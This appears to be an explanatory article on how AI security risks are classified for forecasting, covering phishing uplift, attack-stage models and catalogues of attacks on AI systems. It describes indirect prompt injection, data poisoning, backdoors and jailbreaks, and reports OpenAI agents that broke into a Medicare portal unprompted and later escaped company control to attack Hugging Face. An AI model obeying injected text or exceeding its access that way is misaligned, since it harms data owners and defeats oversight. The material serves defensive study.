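# Sorting AI security risks into categories to forecast capabilities and attack surfaces

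## What AI security risk categories are and what they are used for

Governments, AI companies and researchers sort AI security risks into categories to track how AI can be involved in security breaches and to predict which kinds of breach will come next. An AI security risk is the chance of harm from an attack that uses AI, an attack on an AI system, or an AI system that breaches security without an attacker. A taxonomy is a set of categories with stated rules for what belongs in each.

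The term "AI security risk" covers very different events. A criminal might have a language model write ten thousand phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Someone else might hide instructions in a web page, and an AI assistant that reads the page for its user might follow them and send the user's files to a stranger. Forecasting the phishing requires knowing how convincingly cheap models write and how many criminals use them. The emails still travel through ordinary mail systems, so the filters and payment checks that stop human fraudsters will also stop many of these scams.

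None of that helps much in forecasting the risk from the poisoned page, which depends on how many assistants read outside material, what their users permit them to do, and whether developers can train models to ignore instructions in that material. No complete defence exists. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says the current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do.

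The security company Sophos bases its classification on this contrast. Its *A double-edged bleeding edge* describes malicious use of AI as a problem of productivity and volume, and malicious targeting of AI as more a matter of trust and supply chains. Sophos adds that a statistic such as "AI-related incidents are up 300%" is meaningless if it counts AI-written phishing emails together with a coding assistant that accidentally installed tampered software.

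### Three relations between AI and an attack

A first way to sort these risks is to ask where the AI stands in relation to the attack.

**AI as the attacker's tool.** This category includes the phishing campaign. Analysts usually class threat actors (people, groups or states that might attack) by skill and resources. Forecasters want to estimate uplift, which is how much more a threat actor can do with AI than without it. Uplift can differ a great deal between attack stages, such as reconnaissance, gaining access and removing data.

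**AI as the target.** The poisoned page is an example of prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the model and the text sits in material the model reads. Attackers can also tamper with the data a model learns from (data poisoning) or alter an input so that the model misreads it (an adversarial example). When AI is the target, the forecaster studies the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can put something into a system, take something out or change its behaviour. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) notes that the number of these points grows as organisations develop and connect more technology.

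A trust boundary exists wherever data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. AI systems have many of these boundaries. Rescorla lists the parties and inputs that can compromise the whole system: the company that supplies the model, the sources of its training data, its customers, the documents users feed it, and the outside systems it calls on. A poisoned page crosses a trust boundary when its text enters the assistant's context.

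**An AI agent that breaches security with no attacker.** An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Nobody had told it to attack anything. The next month, OpenAI agents escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

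Cases like these fit badly into the usual convention, which Rescorla follows, of treating misbehaviour as a security matter only if someone intends harm and otherwise as a matter of AI safety. He concedes that the line can blur. The distinction hardly matters to the portal's owner, because an outsider has read internal files whether or not anyone meant harm.

Australia's government was slow to respond to an AI-driven cyber incident partly because it had no category for it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the government had well-designed and well-tested processes for malicious cyber activity, but that they could not identify and handle a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the event was new, so nobody considered its wider implications early. The Prime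 Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear of it until nine days after OpenAI's notification. Some of the delay had a more ordinary cause, which was that OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours.

One event can fall under two relations. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot, wording a request to get around the provider's controls, and then sends out the phishing email it writes has attacked an AI system in order to use it as a tool. Sophos' classification has a similar ambiguity. It puts hijacking an AI-powered workflow to deliver malicious content under malicious use, but poisoning a model's data under malicious targeting, although in both cases the attacker first has to corrupt an AI system. Either choice is defensible, but if two people counting incidents choose differently, their totals aren't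 comparable.

### What makes categories useful for prediction

A taxonomy can be good for teaching or filing and still be useless for forecasting. A taxonomy used for forecasting needs four things, and the first is a clear rule for deciding what belongs in each category.

*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the portal's archived code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubted that the event was "a hack in the normal sense of the term". Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November suggest otherwise. In them, OpenAI describes how its model made the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, which let the model read parts of internal program files and create a small test file. The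 agency's security team had confirmed a vulnerability by 15 September.

So the number of breaches depends on what counts as a breach. There may have been none if a breach means getting past a login, but there was one if it means making a server do what its owner never meant to allow. Forecasters need to choose a definition before they can answer "how many breaches by AI agents in 2027".

Categories should also overlap as little as possible. Otherwise, the same kind of event can count toward two trends at once, or toward different trends from year to year depending on who classifies it. Where overlap is unavoidable, as with the jailbroken chatbot, a rule for which category takes precedence solves most of the problem.

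The categories also need to cover cases nobody has seen yet. Categories built from general features, such as who acted and which boundary the data crossed, are better for this than a category called "other", because a new kind of attack will usually have some combination of those features. Adding "other" is easy and keeps the record complete, but no one can forecast what will fall into it. A scheme that sorted cases only by attacker would have had no place for the Medicare agent.

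The last requirement is that each category be linked to something observable, such as incidents, test results or the price of a service on a criminal market. Otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether a forecast was right. These links are often weak. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects cases of agents misbehaving, and its stated rule excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Yet of the 24 incidents that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from one OpenAI blog post. METR warns that such public material often contains very little detail. A rise in a count like this could mean that agents are behaving worse, or just that another company has started publishing.

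### The AI Risk Repository

People have produced many classifications of AI risk. The best evidence of how many is the AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain. Its first version, released in August 2024, held about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the fourth version in December 2025. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, all but five of which were published after 2020.

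The true number of rival schemes is higher because Slattery and colleagues left out any document that dealt with only one category of risk. That rule would exclude, for example, a classification that covers only attacks on machine-learning models.

The frameworks have little in common. On average, each covers eight of the 24 kinds of harm that Slattery and colleagues distinguish. They also use the same words differently. For example, "privacy" refers to a model leaking its training data in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another. Many of the schemes aim for completeness and let categories overlap, while others keep their categories separate but leave out some risks. Few explain how they will be revised. By the tests above, most would be poor tools for forecasting, though most were probably designed for other purposes.

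To bring order to this, the team built two taxonomies of its own. For each they took an existing scheme, tried to file the collected risks under it, changed the categories where risks would not fit, and repeated the process until the categories settled. The causal taxonomy asks three questions about how a risk arises:

- **Entity:** does a decision or action by a human cause the risk, or one by an AI system?
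- **Intent:** is the harm an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, or an unexpected one?
- **Timing:** does the risk occur before the AI is deployed, or after?

Each question also has an "other" answer for unclear or mixed cases. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by harm or hazard into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The following results come from applying both sets of definitions to the cases above, with tampered training data added for comparison.

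| Case | Entity | Intent | Timing | Domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written phishing mail | Human | Intentional | After deployment | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Poisoned web page read by an assistant | Human | Intentional | After deployment | Privacy and security |
| Tampered training data | Human | Intentional | Before deployment | Privacy and security |
| Agent in the Medicare portal | AI | Unintentional, by OpenAI's account | Other | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

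The phishing mail and the poisoned page get identical answers to all three causal questions and differ only in domain. A forecaster who used the causal taxonomy alone would therefore merge the cases that most need separating. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, suggests using the two taxonomies together as filters, which seems close to essential for security.

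In the Medicare row, it is unclear whether the model counted as deployed, because OpenAI found the incident while reviewing evaluation and training runs. Intent is also hard to classify. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, but the definition of intent includes outcomes expected in pursuit of a goal, and accessing the data was plainly a step towards the agent's goal. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the causal categories simplify, both because many risks arise from people and AI systems interacting and because developers now retrain and update models continuously.

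They also report that the frameworks attribute 42% of the collected risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and place 62% after deployment and 13% before it. These are shares of the risks people have written down, and they don't measure how often anything happens. The database records neither likelihood nor severity. The team also hasn't tested whether outsiders would classify a new risk the same way its own members do, which is probably the most important gap for forecasting. If two coders disagree about where an incident belongs, a trend in that category may only reflect changes in how people code incidents.

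### From categories to forecasts and decisions

Sorting AI security risks into categories is usually the first step, followed by finding gaps, ranking what remains, projecting how capability will grow, checking earlier forecasts against events, and acting on the results.

After sorting the poisoned page as an attack on an AI system, an analyst looks for places where assistants read outside material that no category covers, and for categories that no rule or defence addresses. Researchers from MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have done a version of this for policy. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how they matched more than 1,000 governance documents to categories of risk.

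Ranking usually means asking experts which categories worry them most. Projection needs a measurement that can be tracked over time. A common one is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. Checking means seeing which old predictions came true. Action can mean passing a law, issuing official advice or setting a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards.

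A mistake in one step affects the steps that follow. If phishing and prompt injection are sorted into the same category, experts rank two different risks as one, and whoever checks the forecast later can find evidence for almost any verdict.

No single body does all of this, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the Repository, comes closest. It also keeps an expert survey on priorities, a tracker of reported incidents, a catalogue of countermeasures and a map of governance documents. Its *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a tool that shows risks, incidents and governance documents side by side for each category, linking categories to observables in a way most taxonomies don't.

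AI developers, government institutes and outside evaluators such as METR do most of the measuring of what models can do. Security bodies keep more specialised classifications. The US standards agency NIST and the nonprofit MITRE catalogue attacks on AI systems, and Microsoft has a taxonomy of the ways agents fail. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports on how criminals use AI, which the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had tried to forecast. Sophos offers its own scheme for giving an incident a quick first label, and analysts can then look the incident up in the more detailed catalogues.

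## Sorting attacks that use AI

Analysts can sort attacks that use AI by what the attack damages, by who carries it out, by the step at which AI helps, or by the whole route from a model's abilities to the harm. The choice determines which questions they can answer with a forecast. Sorting by damage helps a government decide which ministries should prepare, while sorting by attacker helps it guess how many people will be able to attack. Sorting by step shows defenders which steps are about to become faster or cheaper for attackers. Estimating losses requires sorting by the whole route, because an attack that becomes twice as easy may still do little harm if few people want to carry it out.

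### What the attack damages

The first broad attempt to forecast such attacks, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Brundage, Avin and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI, so they reasoned from general properties of the technology rather than past incidents. They looked about five years ahead.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sorts attacks into three domains. Digital security covers attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. Physical security covers attacks on people or infrastructure in the physical world, for instance with armed drones or by making self-driving cars crash. Political security concerns a society's ability to debate public matters truthfully and freely and to carry out just policies legitimately. Mass surveillance and forged videos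 of politicians could both damage that ability.

The domains overlap, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their fictional scenarios, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb slips into a ministry's car park, joins the ministry's own robots and kills the finance minister. They file this under physical security, though the target is political, so anyone counting incidents by domain would need a rule for which domain takes precedence.

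The predictions come from six properties of AI that matter for security. The table shows what each one contributes.

| Property | Meaning | Change it leads to | Trait of future attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual use | The same systems and skills serve good and harmful ends | None directly | None directly |
| Efficiency and scalability | A trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and more computing power or more copies multiply the output | Existing threats expand | More effective, more finely targeted |
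| Performance beyond human level | Systems can do some tasks better than any person | New threats appear | More effective |
| Anonymity and distance | Attackers need not be present or see their victims | Existing threats expand | Harder to attribute |
| Rapid diffusion | Software and research findings spread easily | Existing threats expand | None directly |
| Unresolved vulnerabilities | AI systems fail in ways that people and ordinary software don't | New threats appear | More likely to exploit flaws in AI systems |

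Existing threats expand because cheap, easily copied systems let more people carry out an attack. These systems also let existing attackers strike more often and target victims who weren't worth the effort before. People may also be more willing to attack when they expect to escape detection and never see their victims.

New threats can come from AI systems that outperform people, which could imitate a particular voice convincingly or choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm. New threats can also come from weaknesses in AI systems. Changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign might make a self-driving car misread it, and if one server controls many robots, a single attack could make them all fail at once.

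The remaining change is in what a typical attack looks like, which the four traits in the last column describe. Dual use leads to no particular prediction, but the others depend on it. If harmful uses needed separate research, researchers could decline to do it.

Spear phishing is the clearest example of the reasoning. A spear-phishing message uses facts about its recipient and often appears to come from a friend or colleague. Picking a valuable target, researching that person's contacts and writing something plausible all take skilled labour. Ordinary phishing fools very few people, but it pays because attackers can send it to everyone at almost no cost. Attackers have therefore had to trade scale against effectiveness.

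A message is worth sending when the chance that it works, multiplied by the payoff, exceeds the cost. Suppose a hand-written spear-phishing email costs $50 of labour and works one time in twenty. It pays only against victims who will yield more than $1,000. If software cuts the cost to five cents and the success rate stays the same, the break-even point drops to $1, and almost anyone with an email account becomes a worthwhile target.

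Brundage and colleagues reached the same conclusion without numbers. They expected more attackers, including some who don't speak their victims' language, and they expected attackers to become less selective about their targets and send tailored messages in bulk. One example they gave of this trend was spear phishing making up a growing share of all phishing, which a large email provider could check. As evidence that software could write such messages, they cited researchers at the security company ZeroFox, who built a system that automatically wrote tailored tweets and got people to click at a high rate.

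The success rate may fall, though. Brundage and colleagues note that a large provider's spam filter improves with data from all its users, and people may also trust email less once everyone receives convincing fakes. All the predictions assume that adequate defences don't appear. They also give only the direction of each change, with no sizes and no dates other than the five-year horizon, so they are hard to prove wrong.

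The framework covers only cases in which someone aims to undermine another's security. Brundage and colleagues excluded accidents, which they saw as a matter for AI safety research, and indirect effects, such as threats arising from mass unemployment. They also excluded the results of competition between actors who mean no harm, such as developers neglecting safety to stay ahead of rivals, or ever-faster autonomous weapons driving a conflict out of control. They still called the excluded threats "real, important, and urgent."

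The framework therefore does not cover the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal. It covers AI as both a tool and a target, because it includes attackers who compromise an AI system.

### Who attacks, and at which stage

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assessed which attackers would gain most from AI. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, it divided attackers into three classes by skill and resources and judged how much AI would help each class at five stages of an attack over the next two years.

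| Attackers | Reconnaissance | Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Malware and exploits (tools) | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly capable states | Moderate | Uplift | Realistic possibility | Minimal | Uplift |
| Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Moderate | Uplift | Minimal | Minimal | Uplift |
| Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant, but starting low | Moderate, but starting low | None | Uplift |

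Social engineering means manipulating people into doing something useful to the attacker. Lateral movement means getting from the first compromised machine to others on the network, and exfiltration means taking data out. On the scale, plain "uplift" is the second-highest grade, above "minimal" and "moderate" uplift and below "significant uplift".

The NCSC expected AI to help most with handling language and sorting information. A model can write a phishing message without the spelling and translation mistakes that often expose one, and it can pick out the valuable files in a large collection of stolen files. Developing exploits and moving through a network would still depend on human expertise, so the limited gains there would mostly go to groups that were already capable.

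The least skilled attackers gain the most in reconnaissance and social engineering, but they don't necessarily overtake states. The ratings measure change, so a novice who improves a lot may still be a poor attacker. The NCSC predicted that this class would successfully break into more devices and accounts. It expected the most advanced uses, such as generating sophisticated malware, to remain limited to well-resourced states.

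The entry for the most capable states under tools, "realistic possibility of uplift", doesn't fit the scale because it expresses a probability, while the other entries give an amount. The NCSC thought AI could produce malware that evades current filters only if someone trained it on high-quality exploit data, and it wasn't sure that any state had enough. The wording accurately reflects that doubt, but it makes the entry difficult to score afterwards.

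Fixed classes of attacker can also go out of date. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey from Australia's science agency CSIRO, that sorting by actor helps set priorities but overlooks how AI expands and alters what each actor can do. The NCSC thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay, and a novice who buys one no longer fits neatly in the bottom row.

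For its ratings, the NCSC assumed that no breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur in the period, and it left out attacks on AI tools. It expected defensive uses of AI to offset some of the uplift but didn't estimate how much. It also drew partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't retrace its judgements.

The NCSC's follow-up assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), has no such table. It identifies AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development as the most significant change to come, although the 2024 table gave the middle group only minimal uplift in tools. Without a new table, readers can't tell which attackers the NCSC had reassessed.

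### The steps of an attack

Many analysts use a longer list of stages, which they call the cyberattack chain or kill chain. The version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven:

1. reconnaissance
2. weaponisation, meaning the preparation of malware or an exploit
3. delivery
4. exploitation
5. installation
6. command and control, meaning remote control of the compromised machines
7. actions on objectives, such as stealing data

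MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue is more detailed. It lists 14 tactics (an attacker's goals, such as initial access) and many techniques for achieving each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses a chain of attack steps and finds that AI can now support attackers at several of them.

Dividing attacks into stages helps with forecasting because an attack usually fails if the attacker can't complete or afford any one necessary step. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, built Google DeepMind's method on this idea. They argue that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for steps that used to be slow, expensive or difficult. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months. If AI makes that quick and easy, many more people can attempt attacks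 that only well-resourced groups could manage before. AI help with steps that were already easy and inexpensive changes much less.

Their method has four stages:

1. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches, to choose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and denial of service.
2. They looked for the bottleneck in each chain, using breach timelines and experts' estimates of relative cost.
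3. They chose tests of whether a model could do the bottleneck task.
4. They proposed combining the results into a score for how much the model lowers an attacker's costs.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks in place of a basket of groceries. This seems a good way to update forecasts, since analysts can change the basket as attackers change their habits. Rodriguez and colleagues also separate capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and at larger scale. Analysts need to re-estimate who can attack if AI provides capability uplift, and how often they will attack if it provides throughput uplift.

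The misuse records come largely from known state-backed groups using Google's own Gemini models, so they would not include a criminal running an open-weight model on a private machine. The seven chains also mix methods of entry, such as phishing, with outcomes, such as denial of service. One intrusion can combine phishing, malware and an unknown flaw.

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) graded the seven steps of an attack by evidence of AI use rather than by cost. They searched for papers and incident reports on each step and gave it one of four grades: no demonstrated effect, research papers only, some real-world attacks, or large-scale real-world use. Only actions on objectives got "large-scale real-world use". Reconnaissance, weaponisation, and command and control each got "some real-world attacks", as did delivery, exploitation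 and installation, which they graded together.

The top grade for the last step is at least partly a result of how victims and security companies write reports, and may not mean that AI helps attackers most at the end of an intrusion. As Guo and colleagues explain, most incident reports describe the final damage and not the procedure, so nobody can tell at which step the attacker used AI.

The grades also don't show differences within steps. Real attackers had used AI to gain initial access, but its use to keep that access after a restart or password change had appeared only in research.

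Guo and colleagues expect AI to lower the barriers most in reconnaissance and weaponisation, because models can infer missing details from partial information. For example, an attacker who has a compiled program but not its source code may be able to use a model to work out what the program does. Guo and colleagues also expect attacks to become more automated and harder to notice.

Later stages of an attack could change just as much without anyone noticing. Guo and colleagues found that tests for the stages after weaponisation were very limited in coverage and quality, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations often neglected evasion and persistence. Forecasts by stage will therefore tend to reflect the stages that researchers already test.

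Guo and colleagues' grades reflect attackers' adoption of AI, while the NCSC's ratings concern uplift, or how much AI helps attackers. A criminal group may use AI in every campaign and gain little from it, or gain a great deal from a single use that nobody reports. A rise in the grades is therefore only indirect evidence of uplift.

The right list of steps also depends on the crime. Someone running a romance scam doesn't need to install malware or move through a network. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) divides fraud into planning, intelligence gathering, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. It then matches these stages to an AI version of ATT&CK. Social engineering is matched to both falsification and engagement, so converting counts from one list to the other can count the same activity twice.

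### Pathways from cause to harm

Stage lists mostly describe the attacker's work, while a pathway model traces a risk from its source to the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For cyber offence, the hazard is a model with offensive abilities and the event is a cyberattack. The consequences might be damage to critical infrastructure, disrupted supply chains or more international conflict. Developers can intervene early by limiting what the model can do, defenders can make attacks harder, and others can prepare to reduce the damage.

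Chin avoids the usual security term "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks don't clearly have one. The Medicare break-in still fits Chin's categories only partly, because Chin allows for cyberattacks that AI systems carry out without human involvement but classes cyber offence as intentional.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent, whether humans or AI systems cause the harm, and whether the harm reaches people outside the activity. These dimensions are too coarse to predict particular attacks. Chin classifies cyber offence the same way as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on six of the seven, and the only difference is that the attacker need not be human. Chin also treats the harm from cyber offence as largely confined to those directly involved, which looks doubtful because disrupted supply chains and international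 conflict affect others.

The pathways themselves are more useful, though each shows only one scenario and Chin assigns no probabilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do assign them. They define a scenario by its attacker, target and method, and rank attackers on a five-point scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable states. They dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, as well as those where they expected AI to add little. Nine scenarios remained. For each one they calculate:

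expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

To calculate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues estimate the chance of completing each ATT&CK tactic it needs, given success in the one before, and multiply the results. If an attack has three steps with success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%, the overall chance is 4.5%. AI would help this attacker more by easing the bottleneck, which is the last step. Raising that step's success rate from 10% to 30% would triple the overall chance to 13.5%, while making the first step certain would raise it only to 5%.

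To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues first set a baseline using data mostly from before attackers widely used AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

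In the models, expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states. Murray and colleagues partly attribute these falls to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so excluded the most harmful outcomes. None of the four factors was the main driver in every scenario, and skilled attackers didn't consistently gain more or less than unskilled ones.

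The simulated experts also made more cautious predictions than the human experts. For ransomware against small companies, the humans predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The structure is still useful because two people who disagree about the total can find which factor they disagree on.

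Nine scenarios are only a sample, and a route that nobody has modelled adds nothing to the estimate. Damage can also spread from one organisation to another, which matters most in critical infrastructure. Thapa and colleagues therefore organise risk around five mechanisms:

- new abilities for attackers and defenders
- ways into a system through data, models and suppliers
- spread between connected systems
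- loss of effective control by people
- the capacity of institutions to respond

They don't quantify these. The last one is easy to underrate. For example, no list of attack steps would have included the unread warning in the Medicare case.

### Spear phishing under each scheme

Applying all the schemes to the same attack is the easiest way to see how they differ. In this example, an attacker uses AI to write tailored messages that trick employees into sending money or giving up passwords.

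| Scheme | Where spear phishing belongs | Prediction | What a forecaster could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain of damage | Digital security, or political if the target is a campaign | Tailored messages become common because they get cheap | How fast this happens, and who gains most |
| Actor and stage | Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Everyone gains, and the least skilled gain most | How much money victims lose |
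| Evidence of use at seven steps | Outside the steps, under attacks on humans | Use is already large-scale, and messages will become more convincing | How many network intrusions begin with phishing |
| Cost and bottlenecks | A typical attack chain of its own | Attackers spend less effort and succeed more often | Phishing as the opening of other attack chains |
| Stages of fraud | Mainly falsification and engagement | Models can help with particular parts of a scam | Intrusions that follow a stolen password |
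| Hazard, event, consequence | One kind of cyberattack | There are several places to intervene | How often attacks happen |
| Quantified pathway | Amateurs using social engineering against financially attractive targets | Expected losses rise more than in any other scenario with late-2025 AI | How persuasive models really are |

The seven schemes all predict that phishing will get worse, but these predictions aren't all independent, because several rely on the same reasoning about cheap labour. The most precise result comes from Murray and colleagues, who found the largest uplift in their phishing scenario. Its basis is weak, because the estimate comes from simulated experts and neither benchmark measures social engineering. The simulated experts reasoned that current models were already good at writing personal emails and researching targets, which is a sensible reason to expect a large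 effect but can't support a particular multiple.

Where a scheme places a type of attack affects the trends a forecaster sees. The NCSC treats phishing as a stage of an attack, so a surge in AI-written phishing would appear in its table. Guo and colleagues put attacks on humans in a separate category, so the same surge might not change any of their seven steps. A forecaster who looked only at those steps might conclude that AI was having little effect on how attackers get in.

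Direct evidence on phishing is mixed. Guo and colleagues cite a 135% increase in social engineering after ChatGPT became widely used and a 260% increase in voice phishing in 2023, but these figures don't show how many of the attacks AI made possible. They also report that studies from 2023 to mid-2024 found AI-written phishing less effective than human work, while more recent studies found that fully automated phishing could match experts.

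The economics of spear phishing suggest that the earlier studies were less reassuring than they seemed. If an automated message costs a thousandth as much as a hand-written one, it can work far less often and still be more profitable. Forecasters should therefore track both the cost per successful attack and whether AI writes as well as a skilled criminal.

Cost per attack would still be a poor guide to the rarest and most expensive cases. Guo and colleagues describe a fraud in Hong Kong in which criminals stole $25 million by using a deepfake to impersonate a company's chief financial officer on a video call. In a count of incidents, this fraud and a fake parcel notice that costs someone $20 are each one case of social engineering. Of the schemes in the table, only the quantified pathway has a separate term for the size of the loss.

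## Sorting attacks on AI systems and finding new attack surfaces

An AI assistant gains new points of attack whenever its developer connects it to another tool or lets it read another kind of file. To anticipate attacks on AI systems, forecasters usually start with catalogues of known attacks. They can then compare a system's parts with those catalogues to find places where an attack may be possible but nobody has reported one.

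### The NIST taxonomy

The US standards agency NIST maintains a taxonomy for adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how AI models learn from data. The current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, who classify each attack in five ways:

- **System type:** predictive AI, such as a spam filter, or generative AI, such as a chatbot.
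- **Life-cycle stage:** whether the attack happens while developers train the model or after they deploy it.
- **Goal:** making the system unavailable, making it produce wrong results that suit the attacker (a breach of integrity), or extracting private information. For generative AI there is also misuse, which means getting around the developer's limits on harmful uses.
- **Access:** what the attacker controls, such as some of the training data, the model's parameters or its source code. Some attackers can only send the model queries.
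- **Knowledge:** how much the attacker knows about the system, from everything (a white-box attack) to almost nothing (a black-box attack).

The poisoned web page from earlier is an attack on a deployed generative system. The attacker controls only something the model reads and may know nothing about its internals. The attacker's goal in hiding the text could be to make the assistant leak files, give a false answer or stop working, so the NIST index lists indirect prompt injection under privacy, integrity and availability. Direct prompt injection, where the attacker writes to the model directly, appears under those three and under misuse.

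Access is probably the most useful of the five for forecasting, because ordinary product decisions change it. Vassilev and colleagues match each class of attack on predictive AI with the access it requires. Data poisoning requires control of some training data. A backdoor usually requires control of both the training data and the model's later inputs, because the attacker plants a hidden pattern during training and then includes it in an input to the finished model. If a company starts training its spam filter on messages that customers report, it gives every customer a little control over the training data, and a forecaster can look up which attacks that makes possible.

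The taxonomy leaves out ordinary cyberattacks on the computers that run AI. It also leaves out failures that no attacker provoked, such as the Medicare break-in.

### What ATLAS and the OWASP lists add

Unlike NIST's categories, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue separates attacks that criminals use from attacks that only researchers have tried. ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK but covers attacks on AI systems. Since September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique has carried a label for the evidence behind it. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Forecasters can therefore track a technique's progress from research to real attacks.

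ATLAS held 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques at that point. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a phase of work ending in April 2026 added more than 45 new ones, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. The training company EC-Council counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies. This growth reflects how fast people document techniques, which may have little to do with how often anyone uses them.

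The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of security practitioners, publishes short lists of the most serious risks. The lists are for people who build applications, so they mix attacks with weaknesses and errors. The latest list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), came out in August. Prompt injection is first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more freedom to act than its task requires, rose from sixth to third. Misinformation is seventh, although it often involves no attacker.

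For this edition, OWASP checked its members' judgement against incident records for the first time. The security company ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents and found 6,639 detailed enough to sort. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a practitioner vote made up three quarters of the ranking and the incidents one quarter. If the ranking had used only the incidents, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten.

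OWASP attributes this to good defences, which leave fewer successful attacks to record. That may be partly right, but many of the records come from public databases of software vulnerabilities, and tricking one company's assistant doesn't necessarily reveal a flaw that anyone would enter there.

### Why agents changed the categories

A chatbot that only answers questions does most of its harm through people who act on a bad answer, whereas an agent acts on its own output, reads the result and acts again. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) explains that one malicious document can corrupt an agent's reasoning, stay in its memory and later trigger an action that nobody authorised. The damage occurs at a different point from where the document entered, perhaps weeks later, so a category such as "malicious input" describes only the start of the attack.

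The catalogues changed quickly once agents spread. NIST's March 2025 edition has less than a page on agent security. Six months later, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, most of them about agents, and renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The list's categories include poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. Invicti explains that OWASP now uses the LLM list when a model is one component of an application and the agent list when the model itself acts.

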